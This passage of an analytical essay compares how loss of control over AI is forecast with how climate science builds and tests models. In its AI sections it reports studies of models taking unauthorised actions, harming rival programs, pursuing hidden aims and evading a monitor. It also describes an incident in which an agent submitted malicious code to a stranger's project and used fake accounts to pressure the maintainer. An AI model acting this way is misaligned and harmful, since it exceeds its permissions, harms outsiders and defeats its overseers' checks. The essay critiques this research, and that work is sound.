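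Averaging within a factor is also questionable. The models averaged 0.71 on awareness of their situation but about 0.2 on sandbagging and sabotage. If one model's sabotage mark rose from 0.2 to a perfect 1, its evasion factor would rise by only 0.16, because sabotage is one of five aspects. Yet a system needs only one reliable way to disable a monitor to escape it, so an OR gate would fit better than an average.

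### Four hundred simulated cases

Five of the 13 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and five more are open models from other Chinese companies. The other three are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

Huang and colleagues placed each model in sealed test environments with four groups of scenarios. In the first group, an AI extends its own abilities or access beyond what its operators allow. In the second, it harms a rival program that shares its resources. In the third, it pursues hidden aims while appearing to work obediently, and in the fourth, several AIs get around a rule together. Each group has five scenarios with 20 variants each, for 400 cases in total. A model fails a case if it carries out the forbidden action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, misses it. GPT-4.1 also judges afterwards whether the action took place.

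The main result is a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for r, so the last column below adds approximate 95% intervals from the standard formula, which assumes that the data points are independent.

| What the score predicts | Data points | r | Approximate 95% interval |
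|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's average failure rate | 13 | 0.84 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Failure by scenario: self-extension | 65 | 0.51 | 0.30–0.67 |
| Failure by scenario: harming rivals | 65 | 0.55 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Failure by scenario: hidden aims | 65 | 0.62 | 0.44–0.75 |
| Failure by scenario: cooperation | 65 | 0.64 | 0.47–0.76 |
| All scenarios together | 260 | 0.57 | 0.48–0.65 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because the 260 points come from only 13 models, five of which are closely related Qwen models. The score accounts for 71% of the variation (r²) in models' average failure rates, but only 32% for individual scenarios. It is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting which situations will go wrong.

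### What the correlation supports

This is fair evidence that cheap tests can identify the models that will do badly in longer, more expensive ones. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, partly because the same team designed both the tests and the simulated failures. They built every scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion on their own list, so the scenarios could not reveal failures that don't fit the list. Some of the test tasks are also small versions of the outcome they are meant to predict. For instance, the two sabotage tasks measure how often a model gets a risky job past a monitor.

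The instructions in the scenarios also push the models towards harm. In one published example, they explicitly tell the model to keep a secret copy of something it is supposed to destroy. A model that does so is obeying whoever wrote the instructions, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

General capability might also explain part of the correlation. A weak model can't finish a long task or fool GPT-4.1, so it will rarely fail in the required way, and it will also score low on C. Huang and colleagues answer that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are similarly capable but that Gemini fails more often. That is a good point, but it rests on two models. They don't report how well C alone would have predicted the failures, which is the obvious comparison.

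Their retraining experiment is better evidence that motives matter. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples meant to reduce its three worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks hardly changed (86.2 to 85.7). Capability can't explain that drop, but almost any theory would predict that training a model to behave better makes it behave better.

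They also told the monitor which tricks this model was best at. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in the scenarios about rivals and from 22% to 17% in those about cooperation, but the overall rate fell only from 32% to 30%. Because the four groups of scenarios are the same size, failures in the other two must have risen by an average of about four percentage points. Telling a monitor what to look for may therefore make it miss other things.

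### What a test by another group would look like

A more convincing test would use scenarios written by a second group that had no part in designing the score. Huang and colleagues would first fix the tasks and the formula. The second group would then write the scenarios without consulting the list of aspects, leave out any instructions to do harm, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. It would test models released after the formula was final and publish its predictions before running the tests. It would also compare M × C × E with simpler predictors, such as C alone or an ordinary programming benchmark.

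The estimated correlation would still be imprecise. With 50 unrelated models, the interval around an r of 0.84 would shrink to about 0.73–0.91, but it would be hard to find 50 frontier models that don't share training data, methods or ancestors.

### A formula for when a chatbot's answers turn harmful

A simpler prediction by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, drew more press attention. The journal Patterns published their study on 8 October 2026, and Live Science covered it that month in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Johnson and Huo had already presented versions of the formula in two preprints, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* in February and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* in May. A related paper in PNAS Nexus, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like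 AI shifts*, derives the mechanism for a single attention head, one of the components a language model uses to weigh earlier text when it chooses the next word.

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) measures how much they overlap. Johnson and Huo average the vectors of a few acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get B, and of a few unacceptable ones, such as "The Earth is flat", to get D. C is the average for the conversation so far. If C overlaps more with D than with B, the formula predicts bad output at once. Otherwise the answer starts well, and it turns bad later only if B overlaps more with D than with itself. The turn comes after about

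n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

sentences or phrases.

If B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, 1) and C = (1, −2), then C·B is 1 and C·D is −0.5, so good output starts with a lead of 1.5. But B·D is 1.5 and B·B is 1, so each good sentence reduces that lead by 0.5. The lead is gone after three sentences, so n* = 3. The exponential factor, which is 1 in this example, is the attention weight on the original conversation relative to each new sentence.

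Unlike Carlsmith's premises, this account includes a mechanism that produces a number. The derivation greatly simplifies the model, but when Johnson and Huo simulated one full layer with random weights 50 times, the turn came after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simplified version.

In the May preprint, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven open models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, all tiny or old by current standards. They asked each model three loaded questions and predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later. They were right in 19 of 21 cases. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 71% to 97%, and wider if answers to the same question tend to agree. They compared the result with a coin toss, but always guessing the more common outcome would be a harder baseline to beat.

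They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had been harmed by their conversations with chatbots. The more harmful content a conversation already contained, the more likely the next reply was to be harmful, while the conversation's length made little difference. This result fits the formula, but it also fits almost any account in which chatbots continue in the direction a conversation has already taken.

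The formula predicts when text becomes false or harmful, which is narrower than "go rogue" in the headline implies. It has no terms for plans, access to computers or attempts to avoid shutdown. It might become a useful warning tool for chatbots, but the event it predicts is not loss of control.

### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has data on something closer to real loss of control. In July 2026 its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, which had access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) specifies that nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude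 Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11–35%.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

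A single run can't show how often a model would do the same thing again, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this one many times in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started each replay just before the malicious submission, gave the model the summary of earlier work that it relies on during long tasks, and let it continue with simulated tools and no internet. They also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine settings, or 225 for each model.

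With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in every replay. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. They then wrote 100 new simulated challenges and ran Mythos 5 five times on each. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 56–64% if the 500 runs are independent, but widens to about 50–70% if the five runs of each challenge always agree, because there are then effectively only 100 observations.

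Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. A search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four and nothing else as severe.

| What researchers counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
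| Mythos 5 in the original challenge | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Replays with 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 100% |
| The same, with an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 12% |
| Mythos 5 in 100 simulated challenges | About 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Claude models in cyber tests that might have had internet access | 3 of 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude models in all the transcripts searched | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

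The last two rows use a stricter definition of harm, and in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to cause any. The replays start when the model is about to attack, so they measure how often it carries out a plan rather than how often it forms one. All these figures can be correct, but a modeller who needs "the rate of harmful action" has to specify the model, the situation and the starting point.

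The rate also depends on how easy the attack is. When Mythos 5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, such as being unable to open an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly gave up because the attack was harmful or outside the task. So removing the obstacles would probably raise the rate more for Mythos 5 than for Opus 5.

### Back to the behavioural score

Järviniemi and colleagues ran seven other models on the 100 challenges. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Including Mythos 5, there are eight results that Huang and colleagues did not produce. Someone could calculate Huang and colleagues' score for the same eight models and check whether it ranks them by how often they attacked. Capability alone might predict that ranking poorly,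 because Anthropic's newer models attacked much less.

The replays also expose a weakness in how the score measures motives. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, then carried on with it. Most of the other models did the same at least some of the time. All ten tasks that Huang and colleagues use to measure motive rely on questions and dialogue, not on watching a model work with real tools, so a model could do well on them and still attack.

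Simulated tests have a similar weakness. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may behave worse outside tests than their low rates suggest. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret.

### From a rate of harmful action to the chance of catastrophe

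Even a perfect estimate of the rate would supply only the first probability in a fault tree, the chance that an agent makes an attempt. To cause a catastrophe, the attempt must also succeed, go undetected, spread and become irreversible. In July, for example, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour.

Suppose that agents make n harmful attempts, and each has the same independent chance q of leading to catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

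1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 200,000 attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.02% if q is one in a billion and 86% if q is one in 100,000. Replays help to estimate n but not q. Even 200,000 attempts without a catastrophe would rule out only values of q above about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. At that value, the next 200,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of causing one.

Attempts and detection may not be independent, either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's attack, because the mistaken reasoning that led to the attack also made it look justified. Multiplying the rate of attempts by the monitor's usual failure rate would then give too low a figure, as with the barriers in the 2026 bowtie.

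The value of q will also change as systems become more capable, so even a long record from today's models might not apply to their successors. And if people lose control by gradually handing over decisions, there may be no harmful attempts to count.

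## How climate science builds and tests its models, and where its standards weaken

Climate research, which Cowen offers as an example for AI researchers to follow, models both how much the world warms and how much harm the warming does. Physicists calculate the warming from laws they can check in a laboratory, while economists estimate the harm mostly from statistics on past growth.

### Three degrees from one division

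Sunlight warms the Earth, which sheds the same amount of energy by radiating heat into space. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that outgoing heat. If its concentration in the air doubles, the Earth at first loses about 3.9 watts per square metre less than it receives, and it warms until the two are equal again. The simplest climate model is therefore a single division:

warming = F/λ = 3.93/1.3 ≈ 3.0°C

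F is the forcing, the initial imbalance. λ is the net feedback, the extra heat the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. The answer is called the climate sensitivity. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) puts the forcing at 3.93 and the sensitivity at 3°C, which together imply a net feedback of 1.3. It is a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews published research.

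They also built up the feedback from separate processes. In the table, each row adds one process to those above it.

| Process added | Change in heat shed per °C (W/m²) | Running total | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warmer Earth radiates more | +3.22 | 3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Moister air traps more heat, partly offset by faster warming high up | −1.30 | 1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Less snow and ice reflects less sunlight | −0.35 | 1.57 | 2.5°C |
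| Clouds change | −0.42 | 1.15 | 3.4°C |

The total of 3.4°C is a little above the best estimate of 3°C, which also uses other evidence. The cloud figure is the least certain in the table, and changing it alone within its published range, from −0.94 to +0.10, changes the result from 6.2°C to 2.4°C.

The uncertainty is lopsided because λ is on the bottom of the fraction. For all these processes together, λ ranges from 0.51 to 1.81, evenly spaced around 1.16. Dividing 3.93 by the ends of that range gives 7.7°C and 2.2°C, so the possible error upwards is more than three times that downwards. On this evidence alone, nobody could rule out a disastrously sensitive climate.

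But scientists also estimate the sensitivity by comparing the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing that caused it, which gives central estimates between 2.5°C and 3.5°C. They also study ancient climates, such as the last ice age, when the world was 5–7°C colder, or a warm period about three million years ago, when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Forster and colleagues combined all of this evidence into a 90% range of 2–5°C. The methods are largely independent, so their agreement supports the result. The agreement between the 2026 bowtie preprint and expert surveys is weaker evidence, because the surveys supplied some of the preprint's inputs.

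After decades of measurement, the range for climate sensitivity still runs from a third below the best estimate to two thirds above it, whereas the preprint's range for losing control of AI extends about 12% in either direction.

The same division roughly reproduces the warming so far. By 2019 human activity had added a forcing of about 2.7 watts per square metre, but the oceans were still absorbing about 0.8 of that. Dividing the remaining 1.9 by 1.3 gives about 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues' fuller calculation gives 1.3°C, with a range of 1.0–1.65°C.

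### What large models add, and what modellers tune

Climate scientists use general circulation models to predict regional changes that a single global average can't show, such as where it will rain less or how fast the Arctic will warm. These models divide the atmosphere and oceans into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across. Every few simulated minutes, the program calculates how air, water and heat move between the boxes.

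Much of a climate model is based on physical law. Energy, mass and momentum have to balance, and physicists have measured in the laboratory how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The atmospheric part is also closely related to weather forecasting programs, which forecasters check against the actual weather every day.

Clouds are usually much smaller than a box, so the program can't simulate them directly. Modellers replace them with approximate formulas that contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the drier air around it. Observations narrow each number to a plausible range. Modellers then choose values within those ranges that make the whole model behave realistically, a process called tuning. For instance, they may tune the model so that it doesn't gain or lose heat when nothing is forcing it.

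Tuning a model to match observations is legitimate, but those observations then no longer count as independent evidence for the model. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg described in 2020 how their team found its new model too sensitive to match the historical record and adjusted its clouds until the sensitivity fell to about 3°C. They were open about this, and it may well have improved the model. But the model's match with twentieth-century warming no longer shows that its sensitivity is right, because the team used that warming to choose the sensitivity.

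### Projections that had time to be wrong

In a hindcast, modellers run a model over a past period and compare the result with what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) warns that hindcasts are not always independent tests, because models are tuned. The researchers instead tested projections that scientists had published before the warming took place. They found 17 suitable ones, from 1970 to 2001, and compared them with observations up to 2017.

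Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can be wrong because its physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged future emissions. Climate modellers are responsible only for the physics, so Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. In an invented example, a modeller assumes that forcing will rise by 1.5 watts per square metre and projects 0.6°C of warming, but forcing rises by only 1.0 and the temperature by 0.4°C. The ratio of warming to forcing is correct, at 0.4°C per watt per square metre, although the projected warming is 50% too high. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

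That is a good record, although the count slightly overstates it. Three of the 17 projections are scenarios that James Hansen's team at NASA ran on one model in 1988, so the 17 projections come from fewer than 17 models. A projection can also pass because the data are too noisy to reveal an error, which is why Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of the main count.

Some of the oldest models also succeeded partly by luck. Five models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm up, so they responded too strongly. Four still got the temperature about right because they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cited the overall result as a reason to think current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The later projections support that conclusion better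 than the early ones do.

Large volcanic eruptions occasionally allow a quicker test. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, Hansen's team forecast that the haze would cool the world by about half a degree at its peak, and the world then cooled by roughly that much. But a volcano's effect passes within a few years, so it is a weak test of feedbacks that take decades.

These forecasts are all conditional. A climate model calculates how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount, but someone else has to guess the emissions, and the guesses can be poor. *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that climate modellers dropped their highest emissions scenario as "implausible" in June 2026. That undermines the alarming headlines that treated the scenario as the likely future, though it doesn't affect the physics in the models.

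### When better clouds made worse models

Dozens of research groups build their own climate models and run many of the same experiments under a common protocol, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In one experiment, each group suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model. Since every group makes the same change, any difference in the results must come from the models.

This exposed a problem in the sixth round of the project. On average, the new models were more sensitive than the previous generation, and some were far outside the range that other evidence supports. Forster and colleagues trace part of the rise to clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had changed how they represented these clouds to match satellite observations better, which made some models warm more. Some of the hottest models fitted recent warming and ancient climates less well, apparently because the more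 realistic clouds had removed an error that had been offsetting another.

The IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from the thermometer record, ancient climates and studies of individual processes, then used that estimate to narrow the models' projections instead of simply averaging them. It kept the hottest models to illustrate unlikely outcomes that nobody can rule out.

Climate groups share ideas and sometimes whole pieces of code, so agreement among twenty models is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent models would be. The same limit applies to comparing AI forecasts.

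### Published reviews, and a fixed meaning for "likely"

Most of the papers the IPCC assesses have already passed peer review, and the assessment is then reviewed too. Specialists comment on the first draft, and specialists and governments comment on the second. The 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments, which the IPCC published with the authors' replies. Commenting on Forster and colleagues' chapter, Russia's reviewer noticed that the estimate of soot's warming effect had fallen from 0.40 watts per square metre in the previous assessment to no more than 0.2 in the draft, and asked for an explanation. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with such comments properly.

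Someone who doubts a figure can find out whether anyone has raised the same doubt before and how the authors answered. Journals seldom allow this, and readers of Growiec and Prettner's article can't see what its two anonymous reviewers asked. However, the process is slow, with years between assessments, and governments must approve the short summary for policymakers line by line.

The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors separately state their confidence in a finding, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For example, Forster and colleagues judge it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. A forecaster who says only that an AI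 catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening gives a probability without saying how well the evidence supports it.

### From degrees to dollars

Governments want to know what warming costs so they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. That cost is the difference between the economy people have and the one they would have had without warming, which nobody can observe. Adding up the bills for floods and heatwaves is therefore not enough, as Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains.

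Economists summarise this difference in a damage function, an equation that turns degrees into a loss of income. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for combining climate and economic models, used versions in which the damage rises with the square of the warming. In one of them, the share of income that remains after T degrees of warming is

1/[1 + (T/20.46)²]

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, proposed in 2012 to add one more term, (T/6.081)^6.754, which is tiny at first and then grows explosively.

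| Warming | Loss of income, Nordhaus's curve | Loss of income, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 2°C nobody could tell the two curves apart with real economic data, but at 6°C one gives a manageable cost and the other a loss of half the world's income. Weitzman's 50% was also a plausible guess rather than a measurement, and he fitted the curve to it. Titotal's two curves for AI progress were likewise hard to tell apart at first and then diverged widely.

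Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked economic models of climate change in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2013. The abstract begins with his answer, "Very little." He argued that modellers had no theory and almost no data from which to derive a damage function, so they made one up. He called the models "close to useless" for policy and said they created an illusion of precision. His most serious objection was that they gave no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most for deciding how much to spend.

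Defenders of such models reply that governments have to assume some cost, and that an assumption in an equation is at least visible. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make a made-up curve reliable at 6°C. Pindyck instead asked several hundred economists and climate scientists how likely they thought a very large loss of output was. His survey has the same weakness as the AI surveys, but readers can see that its results are opinions.

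### Weitzman's argument about the tail

Weitzman's better-known argument, from 2009, is that the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation even if they are very improbable. Whether they do depends on how fast the harm grows with warming compared with how fast the probability falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further degree of warming triples the harm. If each further degree is a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds three quarters as much expected harm, and the total is finite. If it is half as likely, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total has no limit.

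Weitzman proved a version of this, which he called the dismal theorem. If the probability of outcomes falls slowly enough as they become more extreme, and if people's loss grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero, then the expected loss is infinite, and no amount of spending to avoid it would be too much. An analysis that uses only the best estimate of warming would not show this.

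Nordhaus objected that the result depends largely on the second condition. Taken literally, that condition means people would give up nearly everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of extinction from any cause, and people don't behave like that. Weitzman accepted that a modeller has to set some limit on how bad extinction is, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to choose. Growiec and Prettner's subsistence level of one dollar a year caused a related difficulty.

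The other condition, about how slowly the probability falls, is partly a question of physics, and physicists have made progress on it. Weitzman used the studies available to him to put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C at 5%. Forster and colleagues' range leaves about a 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C. The theorem supplied neither figure, but it showed why the probability of high sensitivity was worth estimating.

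### Estimates from past growth, from trivial to catastrophic

Since Pindyck wrote, economists have tried to replace made-up curves with evidence. They typically compare how fast economies grew in hotter and cooler years, and extrapolate. Their results differ enormously. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) estimates that 1°C of warming cuts world output by more than 20% in the long run. On Nordhaus's curve, going from 1°C to 2°C lowers output by less than 1%. Both estimates come from leading economists and went through the kind of scrutiny Cowen recommends.

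In their preprint *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue that more care won't solve the problem. Heat's economic effect differs between places and changes as people get richer and buy air conditioning, so there isn't enough historical data to estimate it for every case. Economists have to assume that some of these differences don't exist. A few booms and collapses with other causes can then determine the result. When Curtin and Burgess repeated several prominent studies with small changes, the results differed a lot.

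Records of past weather also differ. According to another 2026 preprint, *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections*, small differences between these records can add more to the spread of projected damages than disagreement among climate models does.

Cowen linked to Curtin and Burgess in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2026), remarking that the "whole climate to gdp transmission thing" didn't seem to be working very well. Garvin Jabusch answered in ProMarket that the paper shows the limits of the data, not an absence of harm. He is right about the paper, which explicitly doesn't dismiss the harm from emissions. Treating a failed estimate of damage as an estimate of no damage would be a version of the fallacy that Alexander described.

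*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, tests damage functions against actual economic growth. It starts from the IMF's five-year growth forecasts, which took almost no account of climate. It then adjusts the forecasts for the damage that each function predicts from the weather that occurred, and checks whether this brings them closer to the growth that followed. If the IMF forecast 3% growth and the economy grew by 2.6%, a function that predicted 0.3 percentage points of damage would reduce the error from 0.4 points to 0.1.

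The best functions reduced the average error by up to 0.4 percentage points, or about 6%. Even this small improvement may overstate their merit, because the IMF's forecasts tend to be too optimistic and almost any function that lowers them will make them more accurate. Emmerling and colleagues acknowledge that this bias accounts for most of the improvement, although a few functions also did better at predicting which forecasts would have the largest errors.

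The test was more informative about the extreme functions. The most severe ones implied that several economies should have shrunk in the 2010s, but those economies grew. These functions might still be right about the distant future if damage builds up slowly, but the recent past does not support them. Using a weighted average of the better functions, Emmerling and colleagues estimate that warming since 2010 had made Europe's economy about 1% smaller by 2023.

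### A famous result that depended on Uzbekistan

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published "The economic commitment of climate change" in Nature. They estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to 19% less income by 2050 than it would have without climate change. With high emissions, the loss would reach about 62% by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, the paper was the second most cited climate paper in the media that year, and the US government and the World Bank used its analysis or data in financial planning.

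The paper had used output figures for regions within countries, about twenty per country, where most earlier studies used national totals. This provided far more data points, and both main problems came from the regional data.

Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, found the first problem by rerunning the analysis with a different country left out each time. Removing almost any country hardly changed the result, but removing Uzbekistan cut the loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%.

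In the data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. The World Bank's figures for the country's annual growth over four decades range from -0.2% to 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the drop in 2000 to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices, and the figures for 2000 came from a different source. The statistical model was then fitted to the drop as if it had really happened, so part of it was counted as an effect of the weather.

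The second problem, which Schötz (2025) reported in *Matters Arising*, was that Kotz and colleagues had treated each region of a country as separate evidence, although a recession in Germany affects Bavaria and Saxony together. Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, found that the model's errors in different regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65.

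Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. When someone estimates an average from n observations whose errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 20/13.35, or about 1.5. The twenty regions of a typical country therefore carried little more information than the national total would have. A regression is more complicated than an average, but the effect goes in the same direction. When Schötz corrected for it, the results were no longer statistically significant. The year in which high and low emissions would lead to clearly different losses moved from 2049 to some time after 2100.

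The 2026 bowtie preprint and Huang and colleagues' study of 13 AI models have the same flaw. In all three cases, the mistake undermines the stated precision but not the central estimate.

### What the authors changed, and what remained in dispute

Kotz and colleagues responded by correcting the Uzbek data, leaving out growth figures that spanned two sources, adding a control for long-term trends, and allowing for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their estimate for 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Nature considered these changes too large for a correction. In *Retraction Note*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025) withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025, thanked all four critics by name and said they would submit a new version for review.

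The critics were not satisfied. Hsiang objected that the authors had got back to nearly their original answer by changing their method as well as their data, which he called "antithetical to the scientific method". His objection seems too harsh, because each change addressed a fault that the critics had raised. Still, the result is not firm, since it can be 6%, 17% or 19% depending on reasonable-looking choices.

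Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that his objection remained unresolved, because economic links matter more than distance. His figures support this, since regions of the same country were as closely correlated when more than 1,000 kilometres apart (0.66) as when nearer (0.65). The authors had found that correlation weakens with distance. Both findings can be true because most pairs of distant regions are in different countries, and those pairs bring the average closer to zero.

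Peer review partly worked. One referee thought the results seemed too large and wrote of having "a hard time in believing the results", but approved the paper after some discussion. The referee was right to be suspicious, but suspicion alone is no reason to reject a paper when nobody can find the mistake. Finding it required rerunning the whole analysis, leaving out one country at a time, which referees rarely do.

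The correction was possible because Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, which Schötz used. Without them, critics could have said only that 62% looked too high. Nature published the critiques after review, required Kotz and colleagues to respond, and attached the verdict to the original paper, where later readers will see it. Titotal's critique had no such process behind it. Nature's process took almost twenty months, compared with two for titotal's critique, and other researchers cited the paper 168 times in the meantime.

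Such mistakes also occur outside economics. In September 2026, calculation errors led Nature to retract a 2025 paper about how much the atmosphere's increased demand for water worsens droughts (Retraction Watch, *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors*, 2026).

Another dispute has just begun over a study by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, also in Nature, that attributes $28 trillion of losses from extreme heat to 111 fossil fuel companies. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of such studies, recalculated it in *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (2026). He writes that the total depends on the temperature scale and is $28 trillion in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. If he is right, the calculation has a serious error, because the choice of scale can't change how much money people lost. He also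 reports that 14 mistaken data points from Honduras, out of more than 20,000, account for a third of the total. With all his corrections, the result ranges from a $2 trillion loss to a $5 trillion gain. These are one critic's figures, and he has invited Callahan and Mankin to reply. He too could do the work only because they had made their data and code public.

### Catastrophic warming

None of these damage estimates covers the end of civilisation. Economists fit them to data from years when a country was perhaps a degree hotter than usual, and those data contain no information about what would happen if harvests failed on several continents at once.

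Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and ten colleagues took up that subject in "Climate Endgame", published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. They called the possibility of climate change causing worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They cited an analysis of the IPCC's reports that found warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its probability deserves. They suggested this was partly because governments had set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly because climate scientists prefer to err on the side of caution.

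Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on how warming might kill people on a huge scale, through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how these might set each other off. They also proposed shared definitions. For instance, they defined a "global catastrophic risk" as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. As an example of what researchers can already calculate, they estimated that by 2070 some two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. This estimate measures exposure to heat, and the paper offers no model of how many of those people would move, fight or die, which would depend on how societies respond.

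Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that researchers had already studied extreme warming a great deal, because so many had used the highest emissions scenarios. Both sides have a point. Thousands of papers cover the physical effects of very high emissions, including those in the scenario that modellers have now dropped, but a study of rainfall in a world 4°C warmer doesn't show whether governments in that world would keep functioning.

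"Climate Endgame" gives no probability of extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives the most familiar estimate, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years. In the same table, he gives unaligned AI 1 in 10. He chose both figures by weighing the arguments, much as Carlsmith did for his premises. The physics of warming informs the climate estimate, but someone still has to judge what people would do.

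This is the part of climate research that most resembles the study of an AI takeover. Both concern an event that has never happened, in which the effects of a technical change depend on human institutions that nobody knows how to model. It would be unfair to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction as solid as the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, since climate researchers have no estimate that solid for extinction either.

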